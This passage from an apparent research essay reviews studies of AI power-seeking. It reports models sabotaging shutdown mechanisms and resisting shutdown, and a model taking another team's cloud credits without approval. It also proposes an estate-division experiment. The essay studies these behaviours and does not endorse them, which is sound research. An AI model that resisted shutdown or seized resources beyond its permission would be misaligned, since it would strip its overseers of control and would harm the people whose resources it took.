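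Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, and they list this among the assumptions that need further study. Turner objects that real networks don't learn goals this way, and that the assumption gives very little probability to behaviour like the maze network's. Krakovna accepts that one can't predict from the set alone what an agent will do in a new situation, but thinks one can still predict a tendency to seek power. She also says the result is for standard reinforcement learning and isn't meant to cover language models.

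### One unknown goal or a whole set

The training-compatible set is a little like an admissible set, because the functions in each agree about familiar cases and may differ about new ones. But the training-compatible set is much less selective. If the executor's training never included a ruined estate, the set could contain a function that rates ruin above any fair division, which no acceptable reading of the will would do.

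Krakovna and Kramar's agent, like Tarsney's, has one goal, whereas an agent with open values has to act on the whole set of possible goals. Suppose there are ten possible final states, one of which is shutdown, and ten goals, each of which assigns a reward of 1 to a different state and 0 to the rest. Each state's reward lasts equally long. An agent given one of these goals at random avoids shutdown 90 per cent of the time.

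An agent that averages all ten goals gives every state a score of 0.1. It gains nothing by avoiding shutdown, and it shuts down if avoiding it would lower its score by 0.01. An agent that counts each goal as one vote on the first step avoids shutdown by nine votes to one, but each of those nine goals requires going to a different place. Applying the 90 per cent figure for an unknown goal to an open one therefore requires a decision rule and a forecast of how the agent will choose later.

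### Instrumental behaviour during training

Experiments on language models measure behaviour, so researchers don't need to assume that the system contains a reward function. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks on behaviours such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. In one task, the model manages a team and has to write the daily report after a team member falls ill. The boss may replace the model if he thinks the project will fail. Another language model then judges whether the response shows the behaviour that the task tests for.

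A study by He and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of answers where one was preferred, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

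| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| Preferred answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The further rise to the peak was six tasks out of 76, and the rate was back at 38.2 per cent by the next checkpoint tested, so the peak may be noise. The later fall is better supported, since 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental between the first stage and the last, and only 3 changed the other way. The paper's abstract and main text give slightly different p-values for this fall, all 0.03 or lower. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

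The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o was the main judge, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with it on 69 per cent of responses on average and only 55 per cent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also capped the length of responses, which might have cut off some of the behaviour they were looking for if the model learned to reason for longer before answering.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics or working code gives a model little direct reason to preserve itself or gather resources. They don't conclude that the final model is safe, because its responses can stop showing reasoning about self-preservation or resources while whatever produced that reasoning remains. The benchmark also doesn't isolate the case where final values are left open, because its prompts generally give the model a goal, though some are as broad as having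 the greatest positive impact on climate action.

### Shortcuts in realistic tasks

A written answer about a fictional situation may differ from what a model does with real tools. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-like tasks in a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team was running out of cloud credits. The model could reduce the team's services and request more credits, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the model could interfere with the controls that were about to shut down its machine.

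The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, with rates of about 17 per cent each, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Each condition below had 210 runs. The first row is the baseline, and the other rates were calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
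| Forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 6.7% |
| Forbidden, success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |

When the shortcut was permitted, models took it about 17 times as often if it helped with the task as when it didn't. This supports the modest claim that an agent takes resources when they serve its goal. It is also some evidence against the idea that models gather resources whenever they have no reason not to, since they almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help with the task. But these models had a definite goal, and premise 5 is about agents whose final values leave a choice open.

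In many cases, the model seems to have been trying to finish its work. It tried the official procedure first in 74 of the 83 cases where the run's record clearly pointed to a task-related shortcut. When the official procedure was blocked in the cloud task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, but they caution that the tasks were short and simplified, and that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a model's goals. Reviewers found only 11 runs in which a model clearly said it might be in a test, but models may suspect this without saying so.

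They describe a similar pattern in a study by Hopman and colleagues, who tested models for self-preservation, resource acquisition and the protection of existing goals in realistic settings. The models rarely did these things unless short additions to the prompt encouraged them to act more like independent agents.

### Shutdown tests

In the best-known shutdown tests, Schlatter and colleagues gave models simple mathematics problems and the opportunity to sabotage a shutdown. Some models did so at high rates. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but was still 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

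Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that other researchers, in a follow-up analysis, attributed much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. When a model is told to finish its problems and also to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. This explanation fits GPT-5 and o3 well, since a clearer prompt almost eliminated their resistance, but it fits Grok 4 less well.

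Thorstad separates the claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems would resist even when this led to an existential catastrophe. The tests bear mainly on the first claim. They also provide little evidence about open values, because a user can remove an ambiguity about priority with a single sentence, but there is no fact the user could report that would settle indeterminate values.

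### The missing experiment

No published study seems to hold a task fixed while varying how fully its goal is specified, so the central claim about open values apparently remains untested. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) covers a related subject, a language-model agent that sets its own tasks. Such an agent's instruction can be as vague as maximising its long-term creative impact. The paper examines whether a model trained to follow instructions can become open-ended in this way, not whether openness makes it take more resources.

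A direct test could put a model in charge of a simulated estate. The accounts, tools, deadline and possible divisions would be the same in every run, and only the information about the word "fairly" would change:

| Condition | What the model learns about "fairly" |
|---|---|
| Settled | It means equal shares in half the runs and division by need in the other half |
| Pending | One reading is correct, and a letter will say which before the division |
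| Open | Both readings are acceptable, neither is correct, and nothing will settle the matter |

The settled runs provide the baseline. The main measure would be how much the model takes beyond what it needs to complete either division, such as extra credits, staff time or access to accounts. The software should record this without relying on another model's judgment, and separately record whether the model pays to keep both divisions available.

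If open values produce power-seeking on their own, the model should take more resources in the open condition than in the settled one. If it seeks power for the option value, the model should pay to keep both divisions available when a letter is coming that will settle the question, but not when nothing will settle it. If it takes resources only because they help on every reading, it should take about the same amount in all three conditions.

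The instructions would have to be equally long and clear about what the model may take in each condition. Otherwise, a difference between conditions might come from confusion about the rules, which raised the rate of shortcuts in the office tasks. The experiment would also need to check that the model treats the open condition as open. It could offer a small bonus for equal shares in some runs and for division by need in others. A model that always chooses the division with the bonus is treating the two as otherwise equally good.

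Detecting a change in rare behaviour would require many runs. If the behaviour occurs in 2 per cent of baseline runs, about 200 independent runs per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 8 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise to 4 per cent would take more than 1,100 runs per condition. Repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

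Prompts can only describe open values to a model that training has already shaped, so in a companion experiment researchers could train small agents on the fork, choosing u1 or u2 at random as the reward in each episode. One group would be told which function applied when it reached the junction, and the other would never be told. The first group should learn to go on, which earns a reward of 1. The second should learn to stop, which earns 0.6, because going on would earn it only 0.5 on average. Researchers could then place both groups in new environments with spare resources and no information about which function applies, and compare them with agents trained on u1 or u2 alone.
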